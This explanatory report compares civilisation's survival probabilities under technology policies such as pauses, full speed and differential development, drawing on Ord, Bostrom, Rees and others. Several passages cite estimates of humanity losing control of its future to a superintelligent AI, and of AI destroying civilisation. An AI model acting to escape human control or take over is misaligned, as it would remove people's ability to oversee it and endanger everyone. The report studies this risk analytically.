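# Comparing civilisation's chances of survival under different technology policies

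## What does a probability of survival measure, and which policies are compared?

Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The philosophers, economists and forecasters who study it try to estimate the probability that civilisation will survive the next century or two, and many of them argue that a particular technology policy would raise it. A technology policy is a rule for how fast, in what order and under what restrictions people develop technologies. Nuclear weapons were the first serious case studied. Much of the discussion is now about engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence, and part of the worry is about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

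To check the claim that a pause would improve our chances of survival, we need to know what counts as surviving, until what date, and what sort of probability the speaker has in mind. We also need to know which policy the speaker means, since "a pause" could cover very different ones.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and recoverable collapse

The term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and kept the term for those that are both global and terminal. In these cases, the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

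Later definitions also require permanence but differ in other ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, but Ord described two other ways it could happen in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a disaster wrecks civilisation and the environment, and the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever. In the other, which he called a world in chains, a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever remove it.

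Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the catastrophe in extinction must lie in dying out early, since humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe runs down. She adds that it would not obviously be a catastrophe if humans gave way to successors just as intelligent and capable of a good life. She considers defining the wider concept, existential catastrophe, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. "Large" could mean 90%, she says, and 50% would also be reasonable. Economists sometimes use a stricter definition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

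In this report, an existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a collapse or lock-in that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A lock-in is an arrangement that nobody can later undo, such as Ord's "world in chains". A collapse from which people rebuild does not count, however many people it kills.

The chances of collapse, existential catastrophe and extinction can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation has a 10% chance of collapsing this century, that survivors rebuild after nine collapses out of ten, and that half of the failures to rebuild end in extinction. If nothing else can cause an existential catastrophe, the chance of one is 1%, and the chance of extinction is 0.5%. Treating the chance of collapse as the chance of existential catastrophe would then overstate the latter tenfold. The size of that error depends entirely on the chance of rebuilding,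 which nobody has observed. Bostrom thought it uncertain. A fallen civilisation might lack the easily reached coal, oil and ores that its predecessors used up, though surviving records of how things work would help it.

The order of two policies can even reverse when the measure changes from probability of extinction to probability of existential catastrophe. A world government that froze technology forever, and so prevented the invention of any new weapon, might well lower the probability of extinction. But on Bostrom's definition a permanent freeze is itself an existential catastrophe, because it closes off everything humanity might have gone on to do, so the policy scores very badly on that measure. Bostrom names advanced surveillance as one means that could keep such a government in place.

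The wider event is also harder to observe. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that only its inner circle knows is permanent. The catastrophe happens on the day of the takeover, but everyone else still rationally hopes for a rebellion. In a case like that, people in 2100 could wrongly believe that civilisation had survived.

### Hazard rates and the survival formula

Survival probability is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs before a stated date under a stated policy. The calculation starts from the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. The hazard rate for 2090, for example, applies only to futures in which civilisation reaches 2090.

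Write δ for the hazard rate and S for the probability of having survived to date t. Over a very short interval dt, civilisation loses a fraction δ·dt of whatever survival probability it still has. So S falls at the rate δ × S, starting from 1, and the solution is an exponential:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The probability of survival is e raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk, which is the sum of the hazards over the whole period. The cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a cumulative risk of 1.39 means a 25% chance of survival.

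If the hazard is 0.1% a year for 200 years, the cumulative hazard is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and civilisation's chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Subtracting the cumulative hazard from 1 gives 80%, which is close enough here, but over 1,000 years it gives zero, when the correct answer is 37%.

Ord published a risk estimate of one in six for the coming hundred years. If the same risk applied to the century after that, which Ord does not claim, civilisation's probability of surviving both would be 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.69. The formula gives the same answer if we first convert the one-in-six probability into a cumulative risk for the century, which is −ln(5/6), or 0.182, rather than 0.167. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year. Some estimates are per year and others per century, and people do mix them up.

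Nature could account for almost none of a risk this size. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.02% over two centuries. The estimate is based on the record of natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. The rest of the risk would have to come from things people do, which is why technology policy is relevant.

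Under this formula, any constant hazard, however small, accumulates without limit, so the probability of surviving forever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If the 0.1% hazard halved every century, cumulative risk would never exceed about 0.14, and civilisation would have an 87% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The time of perils hypothesis holds that the real hazard behaves somewhat like this, and is high now but will be very low if civilisation gets through a limited period.

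### Chance, frequency and credence

"Probability" can refer to three things. A physical chance is a feature of the world, whether or not anyone knows about it. A frequency is the share of similar cases in which an event has happened. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

The first atomic bomb test shows how physical chance, frequency and credence can differ. Before the test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physical chance of this was zero, and there was no frequency because nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb. But people who did not know it was impossible had a credence above zero, and Bostrom argues that this made the test the first existential risk created by humans. A decision-maker can act only on what she has reason to believe at the time, so she must use probability in the subjective sense.

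Frequencies help estimate the risk from natural hazards. Geologists and astronomers can estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years. The method fails for new technologies. Ord told Fitch that accurately estimating the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event might take a thousand trials, with at least ten occurrences among them, but humanity cannot let an existential catastrophe happen even once. Humanity's long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only a species that has survived can consult its record.

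That leaves credence, or something near it. Greaves separates what a person happens to believe from what the evidence supports, which philosophers call evidential probability. Ord says that work on existential risk must rely on evidential probability. Greaves also defends the idea that large-scale events can have their own kind of chance. President Kennedy is said to have put the odds of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks that even if the laws of physics had already fixed the outcome, he might have been right about the chance in a sense defined by a good theory of political crises. No such theory exists in usable form, so in practice Kennedy's figure was a credence.

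Informed people can hold very different credences. Bostrom compares Kennedy's estimate with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy. Von Neumann reportedly said it was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. He gave no date, so the absence of such a war so far does not strictly refute him. The usual way to make people take their credences seriously is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet, but that fails here too. Bostrom notes that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could not collect.

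### State risk and transition risk

Hazards also differ in whether their risk accumulates over time. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Large nuclear arsenals on alert create state risk because every further year brings another chance of accident or escalation. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, however long the world waits first. The atomic test was a transition risk. Postponing it by ten years would not have made it more dangerous, and would have made it less dangerous only if physicists had used the time to check their calculations.

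In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls transition risk "step risk". *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of that book, attributes much of his dislike of fast progress in computer hardware to his judgement that the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI is low compared with the step risk of creating it.

Two recent models of AI development combine state risk and step risk in one equation. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), state risk accumulates with each month developers spend at a given level of capability, and step risk accumulates with each unit of capability gained. The scenario assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe over the period of rapid AI progress, which is a cumulative risk of ln 4, or about 1.39, half of it state risk and half step risk. Either half alone would leave a 50% chance of survival, and the two together leave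 25%, because adding cumulative risks multiplies the survival probabilities. Since the 75% is assumed, the model offers no independent evidence that the danger is so large.

The split does show that stopping development doesn't remove all the risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same 75% figure, a pause in AI development stops the step hazard, but the state hazard of existing systems continues and falls only as safety research progresses. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object more broadly that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which cannot be right if any risky technology already exists.

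### The rival policies

Five policies recur in the debate, and most real proposals are a version or a mixture of them.

*Full speed* means that people develop every technology as fast as money and talent allow, with no limits added for the sake of long-term survival. *General slowing* holds back all science and technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace such sentiments at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models an extreme form of general slowing, a pause in all science, which delays humanity's entry into a time of perils.

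*A pause on one technology* lets work on the others continue. The best-known demands concern AI, such as the Future of Life Institute's call in 2023 to pause its development. A long delay to a single technology also counts. For example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

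Under *reordering*, governments and funders delay dangerous technologies and advance protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom named this differential technological development, and it is also commonly called differential technology development. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons and the means of spreading them. Research as a whole might not slow down.

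*Strict enforcement against misuse* lets development continue but controls who may use the results and how. Bostrom's example is a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom, including a self-copying device able to destroy the biosphere. He wanted temporary but effective limits on the use of such machines and thorough monitoring until defences existed, with force as a last resort against states that refused to join, but he did not insist on a ban.

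He was sceptical about bans in general. He wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach could end civilisation. Others dispute how far this holds, but it matters for every restrictive policy in the list. A pause that every laboratory observes is a different policy, with different hazards, from one that a laboratory secretly breaks, so anyone who gives a survival probability for "a pause" has to specify which they mean.

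S(policy, date) is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs before a given date if the world follows a given policy. For example, S(full speed, 2100) is the probability of surviving to 2100 if the world develops everything as fast as it can, and S(reordering, 2100) is the same probability if the world develops protective technologies first. Each policy has its own hazard rate in each year, and the formula combines these rates into a single probability of survival.

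Which policy gives the higher chance of survival can depend on the date chosen. Suppose two hypothetical policies both begin in 2030. Policy A has a hazard of 0.3% a year for thirty years and 0.02% a year after that, while policy B has a hazard of 0.1% a year throughout. S(A, 2060) is 91% and S(B, 2060) is 97%, so B looks safer at that date. The two probabilities are equal around 2135, and A's is higher from then on. S(A, 2230) is 88% and S(B, 2230) is 82%.

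## Does a risk mean anything without a stated alternative?

S(policy, date) takes two inputs, but most published estimates of civilisation's chances of survival specify only the date. A natural objection is that such estimates mean nothing, because every risk is relative to an alternative.

The objection combines three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The strongest is that a survival probability has no definite value until someone specifies a policy, much as "forty miles away" means nothing until someone says from where. A more modest claim is that only differences between policies matter to a choice, so a decision-maker can ignore any risk that all her options share. The third is that calling a policy "too risky" just means that it is worse than some other policy people could adopt.

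### What Rees and Ord were estimating

In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the cosmologist Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation will survive to the end of the century at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, Rees explained that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die. His estimate therefore includes disasters from which people might recover, so it is not a 50% chance of existential catastrophe.

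Rees named no policy either. He told Vision that his even odds showed he was open-minded about whether things would improve or end in some kind of catastrophe. He hoped people would steer technology towards environmentally benign uses, but he expected worldwide regulation of dangerous science to be very hard to enforce. So his 50% has to cover both futures in which people change course and those in which they don't, and he didn't say how likely each was. Tickell found the figure too pessimistic because he had greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense, "at least once the problems are recognised". The two men may have agreed about how dangerous the technologies were and disagreed only about how people would respond.

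Ord was more explicit. His one in six is his best guess about what will happen, allowing for what people will do about the danger. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the risk this century at about one in three if humanity mostly keeps ignoring these threats while its power grows. He expects people to do better than that, partly because near misses with AI or engineered pathogens would probably make them take the threats more seriously. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said humanity will probably remove one and could basically remove both if it made a serious effort.

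That gives three survival probabilities for the same century: about 67% if people mostly ignore the risks, 83% on Ord's overall forecast, and close to 100% if they do everything they can. The 83% is compatible with quite different views of the future. Someone could arrive at it by being sure that humanity will make a moderate effort and halve the risk, or by thinking humanity equally likely to ignore the danger or to eliminate it.

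Ord's estimate for AI has the same structure. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if they do. Multiplying these gives his published figure of 10%. A government deciding whether to permit such a system shouldn't use the 10%, because that figure includes the 50% chance that nobody builds one. On Ord's figures, building the system would raise the risk of losing control to it from zero to 20%.

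### One forecast, opposite opinions

An unconditional forecast is a weighted average of the survival probabilities under each policy, with the weights being the chances that the world adopts them. If the only possibilities are a pause and full speed, and p is the chance of a pause, then

S = p × S(pause) + (1 − p) × S(full speed)

Four imaginary forecasters show how much the average can hide.

| Forecaster | Chance of a pause | Survival with a pause | Survival at full speed | Overall forecast |
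|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| Ben | 70% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Chloe | 70% | 75% | 95% | 81% |
| Dev | 30% | 90% | 60% | 69% |

Ana's forecast is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 81%. Ben also says 81%, but he thinks a pause would make no difference. Chloe says 81% too, and she thinks a pause would be a terrible mistake. A survey that asked these three for their probability of survival would record perfect agreement. Dev, meanwhile, looks much more pessimistic than Ana, but he agrees with her completely about what a pause would do and merely thinks that governments are less likely to agree to one. (All four are describing futures in which the world comes to adopt each policy, and imposing a policy on a reluctant world might turn out differently.)

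So a forecast can be definite without stating a policy. Ben, Chloe and Ana have each given a definite number, and an insurer who couldn't influence policy might want nothing else. Ord regards his overall forecast as the clearer quantity. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a probability normally just means your best guess of the chance that something happens, whereas it is hard to pin down what "business as usual" refers to. He admitted that overall forecasts are awkward too, because the forecaster must account for whether people will follow the forecaster's advice. If Ord's book persuades governments to act, the risk falls and his one in six becomes out of date.

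The average doesn't show which policy to choose, and a change in it doesn't show that a policy worked. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives two reasons why he now thinks the existential risk from climate change is lower than when he wrote his book. Humanity's response has lowered the risk by reducing emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes. The likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C when he wrote the book and is now 2.5°C to 4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely than people had feared. Policy didn't make the climate less sensitive to carbon dioxide, so someone who compared only the old and new risk figures would wrongly credit policy with the whole reduction.

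### An asteroid that nobody can deflect

The averaging argument still requires policies to average over. A danger that no policy affects is a cleaner test of the claim that a survival probability makes sense only for a given policy.

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid 100 kilometres across, and calculate that it has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the Earth in 2090. Nothing people could build by then would move it, and no shelter would save anyone. Then S(full speed, 2100), S(pause, 2100) and the probability of surviving to 2100 under any other policy all contain the same factor of 0.999. The one in a thousand is a meaningful probability even though no alternative policy would change it. The asteroid may miss, but nobody can choose that outcome.

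This example is more realistic than it sounds. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that none of the deflection methods he had looked into would work on asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across has about a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre across, so it is about a thousand times harder to deflect. He put the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in an average century at about one in 1.5 million, and much lower for the next hundred years, because astronomers have tracked the known ones and none is on course to hit. In a Sunday Times interview excerpted by CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, Rees said he isn't too worried about asteroids because we know the odds and they are very long. The physicist David Deutsch rejects nearly all numerical estimates of existential risk, but he told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that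 we can calculate the chance of an impact from the asteroid belt because we have a good explanation of how its asteroids move.

The strongest of the three claims is therefore false, but a weaker version is true. When the chance of survival differs between policies, a forecaster who states neither the policy she assumed nor the weights she gave to different policies has left out information that a decision-maker needs.

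Policy may also matter in the asteroid case, because it could change the probability of surviving an impact even if nothing people do changes the probability of the impact itself. Ord pointed out that it is unclear whether even a ten-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone, and that stockpiled food or food substitutes might save some people. If so, a policy of building food stores would raise the probability of survival.

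The choices available can affect when a catastrophe counts as having happened. Ord dates it to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, rather than to the day people die. For an asteroid, that could be the last day someone could have launched a deflection mission or begun storing enough food. A new method that works at shorter notice would make that day later. On this definition, we can't say whether an existential catastrophe has occurred by 2100 without knowing what people could still do in 2100.

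### Why the level still matters

The claim about choice is more defensible. Suppose a decision-maker must choose between two policies, and both leave her exposed to the same undeflectable asteroid. The asteroid multiplies both survival probabilities by 0.999, which leaves their order unchanged, so she can ignore it when ranking the policies by survival.

But she can't ignore it when she asks how *much* better one policy is. Suppose a policy would remove a 10% risk and leave every other risk as it was. If the remaining risk is also 10%, the policy raises the chance of survival from 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points. If the remaining risk is 90%, it raises the chance from 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, to 10%, a gain of one point. In general, removing a risk r adds B × r to the chance of survival, where B is the chance of surviving everything else.

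The difference between nine points and one matters if the policy has a downside. Suppose it would impose hardships on people now, and a government judges that it is worth adopting only if it adds at least five points. The government should then adopt the policy in the safer world and reject it in the more dangerous one, even though the policy removes the same danger in both. The result is different if the only downside is that a surviving civilisation ends up 5% poorer, because that loss occurs only in futures where civilisation survives. In both worlds, removing the risk multiplies the chance of survival by 10/9, which more than makes up for the 5% loss.

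Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation whatever anyone does should see little value for civilisation's survival in preventing a 10% risk from engineered pathogens. If she then learns of a policy that would make AI safe, the value of preventing the pathogen risk rises from one percentage point of survival to ten. Each effort makes the other more worthwhile, and evaluating them separately would miss this.

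Uncertainty about the levels of risk therefore matters too. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the reviewer MichaelA quotes Ord's caution that each of his estimates for particular dangers "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and suspects that the real uncertainty is greater. Ord's overall estimates, one in three if humanity doesn't respond to the danger and one in six if it does, differ only by a factor of two. But if both are three times too high, the true figures are one in nine and one in eighteen, and responding still halves the danger. An error common to both estimates can shrink the benefit of the better policy without changing which is better, but an error in only one of them can reverse the order.

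### Surgery and Russian roulette

According to the claim about language, no risk is too high in itself. Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun and one bullet carries a one in six chance of death. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), an article on Ord's book, quotes Rees's verdict that taking that gamble would be "blazingly foolish" unless you place very little value on your life. Yet a patient who will otherwise die within months may sensibly accept an operation with the same chance of death. The gambler can avoid the danger by refusing to play, but the patient who refuses surgery still has the disease.

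In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which some people compare it. Declining to build it isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity remains exposed to war, engineered pathogens and other dangers people may invent.

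His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has another 40 years to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

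(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk x below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the enormous gain in lifespan. If successful superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would hold only for risks below one in three.

These thresholds concern how long people now alive can expect to live, not civilisation's chance of survival. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is true of everyone now alive, as it was of every earlier generation, but civilisation has continued because people had children. He says that he is considering only the interests of existing people and leaving future generations for later work.

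The threshold changes if we ask about civilisation's survival instead. Suppose a successful launch would remove every other existential risk. Launching then raises the chance of survival only if x is smaller than the existential risk of never launching. If that risk is 10% over the period in question, the highest acceptable risk from AI is 10%, not 97%. A longer period raises this limit because the risk of never launching accumulates.

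Bostrom's analogy shows that a 10% risk isn't automatically intolerable. But the case for surgery relies heavily on assuming that the patient must have the operation today or never.

### Between "never" and "now"

Bostrom himself points out that a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Most of his paper concerns a timing model that compares launch dates, rather than comparing launching with never launching.

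A calculation with his assumptions shows how much the option of waiting matters. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a year's safety work would reduce it to 15%. Launching today gives an average life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Waiting a year raises the average to roughly 1,162 years, even though about 2.5% of people die during that year. Launching today is therefore far better than never launching, but worse than waiting. Pointing out that 20% is well below 97% doesn't justify launching today, because that compares it with never launching rather than with waiting a year.

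There are other options between the extremes. People could use narrower AI to develop medicines without building superintelligence, or they could pursue treatments for ageing by other means. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies could justify waiting much longer, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think adding more launch dates would fix the argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that many people, himself included, care about future generations, and he thinks most people wouldn't accept a large chance of killing everyone in exchange for very long lives. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The heart patient agrees to his own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, though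 he concedes that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban.

On Häggström's view, a launch could be wrong even if it raised civilisation's chance of survival, because the people exposed to the danger hadn't agreed to it. This complicates the claim about language, because "too risky" would still mean worse than an available option, waiting, but "worse" would no longer mean "less likely to end in survival". A majority vote wouldn't fully resolve the problem of consent. As Bostrom notes, old or seriously ill people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy people do, and a vote to delay would expose them to a danger that the majority mostly escapes.

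### Risks on both sides

A policy that reduces one danger often increases another. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called the danger a policy aims to reduce the *target risk* and the dangers it creates or worsens *countervailing risks*. They sorted these trade-offs by whether the new danger is the same kind as the old one and whether it affects the same people. The second distinction matters less for existential catastrophes because they affect everyone, although a delay can move a danger from people alive today to their grandchildren.

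The astronomer Carl Sagan worried, for example, that technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Whether to develop it depends on how the natural risk of an impact compares with the added risk that somebody will cause one. Deutsch told Walker that Sagan was mistaken and that people should develop such defences faster. He also argued that attempts to slow the growth of knowledge are "a recipe for civilisation to be destroyed". He said that past civilisations perished because they lacked a little more knowledge about things like hygiene and irrigation, and that none perished from having too much science. This is a fair warning that restraint has risks, but no earlier civilisation knew enough to build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus, so we can't learn from their history how dangerous such knowledge is.

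Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could backfire. Some bring back the danger the pause was meant to reduce. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less cooperative countries. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, which would make later progress abrupt and harder to control. Others replace that danger with a different one. An exemption for national security might put AI under military control, and the apparatus needed to enforce a worldwide ban might help a totalitarian government take power, perhaps permanently.

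Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these dangers, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. It does show that we can't work out S(pause, date) just by removing the AI risk from the survival probability at full speed. Suppose AI adds a 10% risk and civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving everything else, which makes 81% overall. A pause that removed the AI risk would raise this to 90% if nothing else changed. If the pause also lowered the chance of surviving everything else to 80%, the overall chance would be 80%, slightly lower than without the pause.

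### Choosing the baseline

Saying how much a policy raises or lowers risk requires a baseline, which is another policy to compare it with. The choice of baseline doesn't affect which of two policies gives the better chance of survival, but it can make the same policy sound protective or reckless. On Ord's figures, the response he expects from humanity halves the risk compared with mostly ignoring it, but adds a risk of about one in six compared with doing everything possible. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that perhaps the headline figure should be one in three, roughly the difference in risk between carrying on as usual and doing everything possible.

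The most popular baseline, business as usual, is also one of the vaguest. Suppose governments' spending on protection against engineered pathogens has doubled every five years. Business as usual could mean that spending stays at its present level or that it keeps doubling, which would make it sixteen times higher after twenty years. A new programme might look like a large increase compared with the first baseline and a cut compared with the second.

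Baselines go out of date too. Many of the most severe climate predictions assume RCP 8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. Ord writes that the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the lower two. Anyone who still measures a new climate policy against RCP 8.5 will credit it with preventing emissions that would not have happened anyway.

The choice of baseline also determines who has to prove their case. Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, people should hold off on any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Refusing to build nuclear power stations avoids the risk of a meltdown but may mean burning more coal, which causes deaths and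 warms the planet. A principle that prohibits nuclear power because of its possible harms should therefore prohibit coal as well. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful as a guide only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

The strong precautionary principle, if applied evenly, forbids both building superintelligence and banning it worldwide. Nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, or that a ban wouldn't end in a permanent dictatorship or leave humanity without a defence it turns out to need. People who invoke precaution against one option have usually treated the other as the safe default.

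Defenders of precaution can adopt a weaker principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take cost-effective measures. This avoids Sunstein's objection but leaves open which measures meet that standard. They can also reserve strict precaution for the worst outcomes, and Sunstein has some sympathy for a narrower principle aimed at catastrophe. This works well when only one option could end in extinction and the others merely cost money. When every option carries some chance of existential catastrophe, precaution can't determine which to choose, and somebody has to estimate the risk of each.

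## By what methods are survival probabilities calculated?

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources of published estimates and found that 45% relied at least partly on the judgement of the author or other people, without direct reference to specific data, models or arguments. The rest calculated their figures from humanity's record so far or from a model of how a catastrophe would happen.

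To test whether a calculation can help anyone choose a policy, one can change only the policy and see whether the result could differ.

### The survival record

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot calculate an extinction rate by counting past cases, but its long survival is evidence against a high rate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this evidence to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including causes nobody has thought of.

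The length of time humans have already survived can be used to estimate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. If natural causes drive species like ours extinct at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so higher rates are almost ruled out. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second limit to one in 870,000, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

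The one in ten is the probability of our survival record given the rate, not the probability of the rate given the record, which also depends on how plausible the rate seemed beforehand. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a rate of one in 87,000 could put our survival down to moderate luck, but nobody could reasonably do that for a rate that gave us only a one in a million chance of surviving this long.

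A more serious worry is the observer selection effect, which arises because only survivors can look back on their own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by adding a second random event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past, and considering only species that reach it.

The effect is small in the simplest version of the model, where a species is equally likely to start doing science in any year. Even if this typically takes billions of years, the one-in-ten limit loosens only from one in 87,000 to about one in 53,000, because in a very dangerous world the few species that start doing science do so early. Suppose the extinction rate is one in 1,000 a year and scientists normally take a million years to appear. The few species that produce scientists at all will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they will look back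 on a much shorter history than ours.

The bias becomes severe only if scientists cannot appear early. If a species always needs exactly 200,000 years to produce them, then every species that studies its past finds at least 200,000 years of survival, and its record is no evidence of how high the extinction rate is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At an annual extinction rate of one in 10,000, our chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million), and they ask why anyone who accepts such unlikely luck should deny that scientists might appear early. They also note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

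They then check the limit against evidence that our own existence is less likely to distort. The limit is consistent with *Homo erectus* lasting over 1.7 million years, and with the highest fossil estimate they cite for typical mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, which would be hard to reconcile with the limit if most of them threatened extinction. But the largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, so most eruptions of that size probably don't.

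These calculations do not limit the risk from dangers that people create. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if Kennedy was right about the odds of war in 1962, and if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest limit. Their method proves little when applied only to the 81 years that civilisation has survived since 1945. The same one-in-ten standard rules out only hazards above 2.8% a year, and at that rate civilisation would have about a 0.3% chance of surviving another two centuries.

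The calculation also cannot distinguish between policies, because its only inputs are a rate and a length of time. It gives the same limit whether the world pauses technology or develops it at full speed. A record could distinguish policies if many civilisations had tried each one, but we know of only one civilisation. Natural risk, like an asteroid that no policy could deflect, lowers every policy's chance of survival by nearly the same small proportion.

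### Arguments from our position in time

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed that we are not observing it at a special moment. Let r be the fraction of its total lifetime that has already passed. If every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 95% chance that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The future lifetime is the past lifetime multiplied by (1 − r)/r, which is 39 when r is 0.025 and 1/39 when r is 0.975. So, with 95% confidence:

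past/39 < future < 39 × past

For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The same reasoning gives the chance of ending within the next T years as T/(past + T), or 0.05% for the coming century.

Gott's formula wrongly assumes that we know nothing except the age. It gives a man of 100 a 95% chance of living another 2.5 to 3,900 years, which we reject because we know how long people live. A forecast for humanity based on age alone likewise leaves out what we know about its situation, including that it has recently built nuclear weapons.

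The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, John Leslie and Gott developed in different versions, often uses birth order instead of time. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, that humanity will either end soon, after 200 billion births in total, or spread widely and end after 200 trillion, and that you start with a 1% credence in the early end. If you should reason as though you were a random member of all the people who will ever live, your chance of having your particular place in the birth order is one in 200 billion if the end comes early and one in 200 trillion if it comes late. Your place is therefore a thousand times more probable if the end comes early. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an early end by a thousand, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which raises your credence from 1% to 91%.

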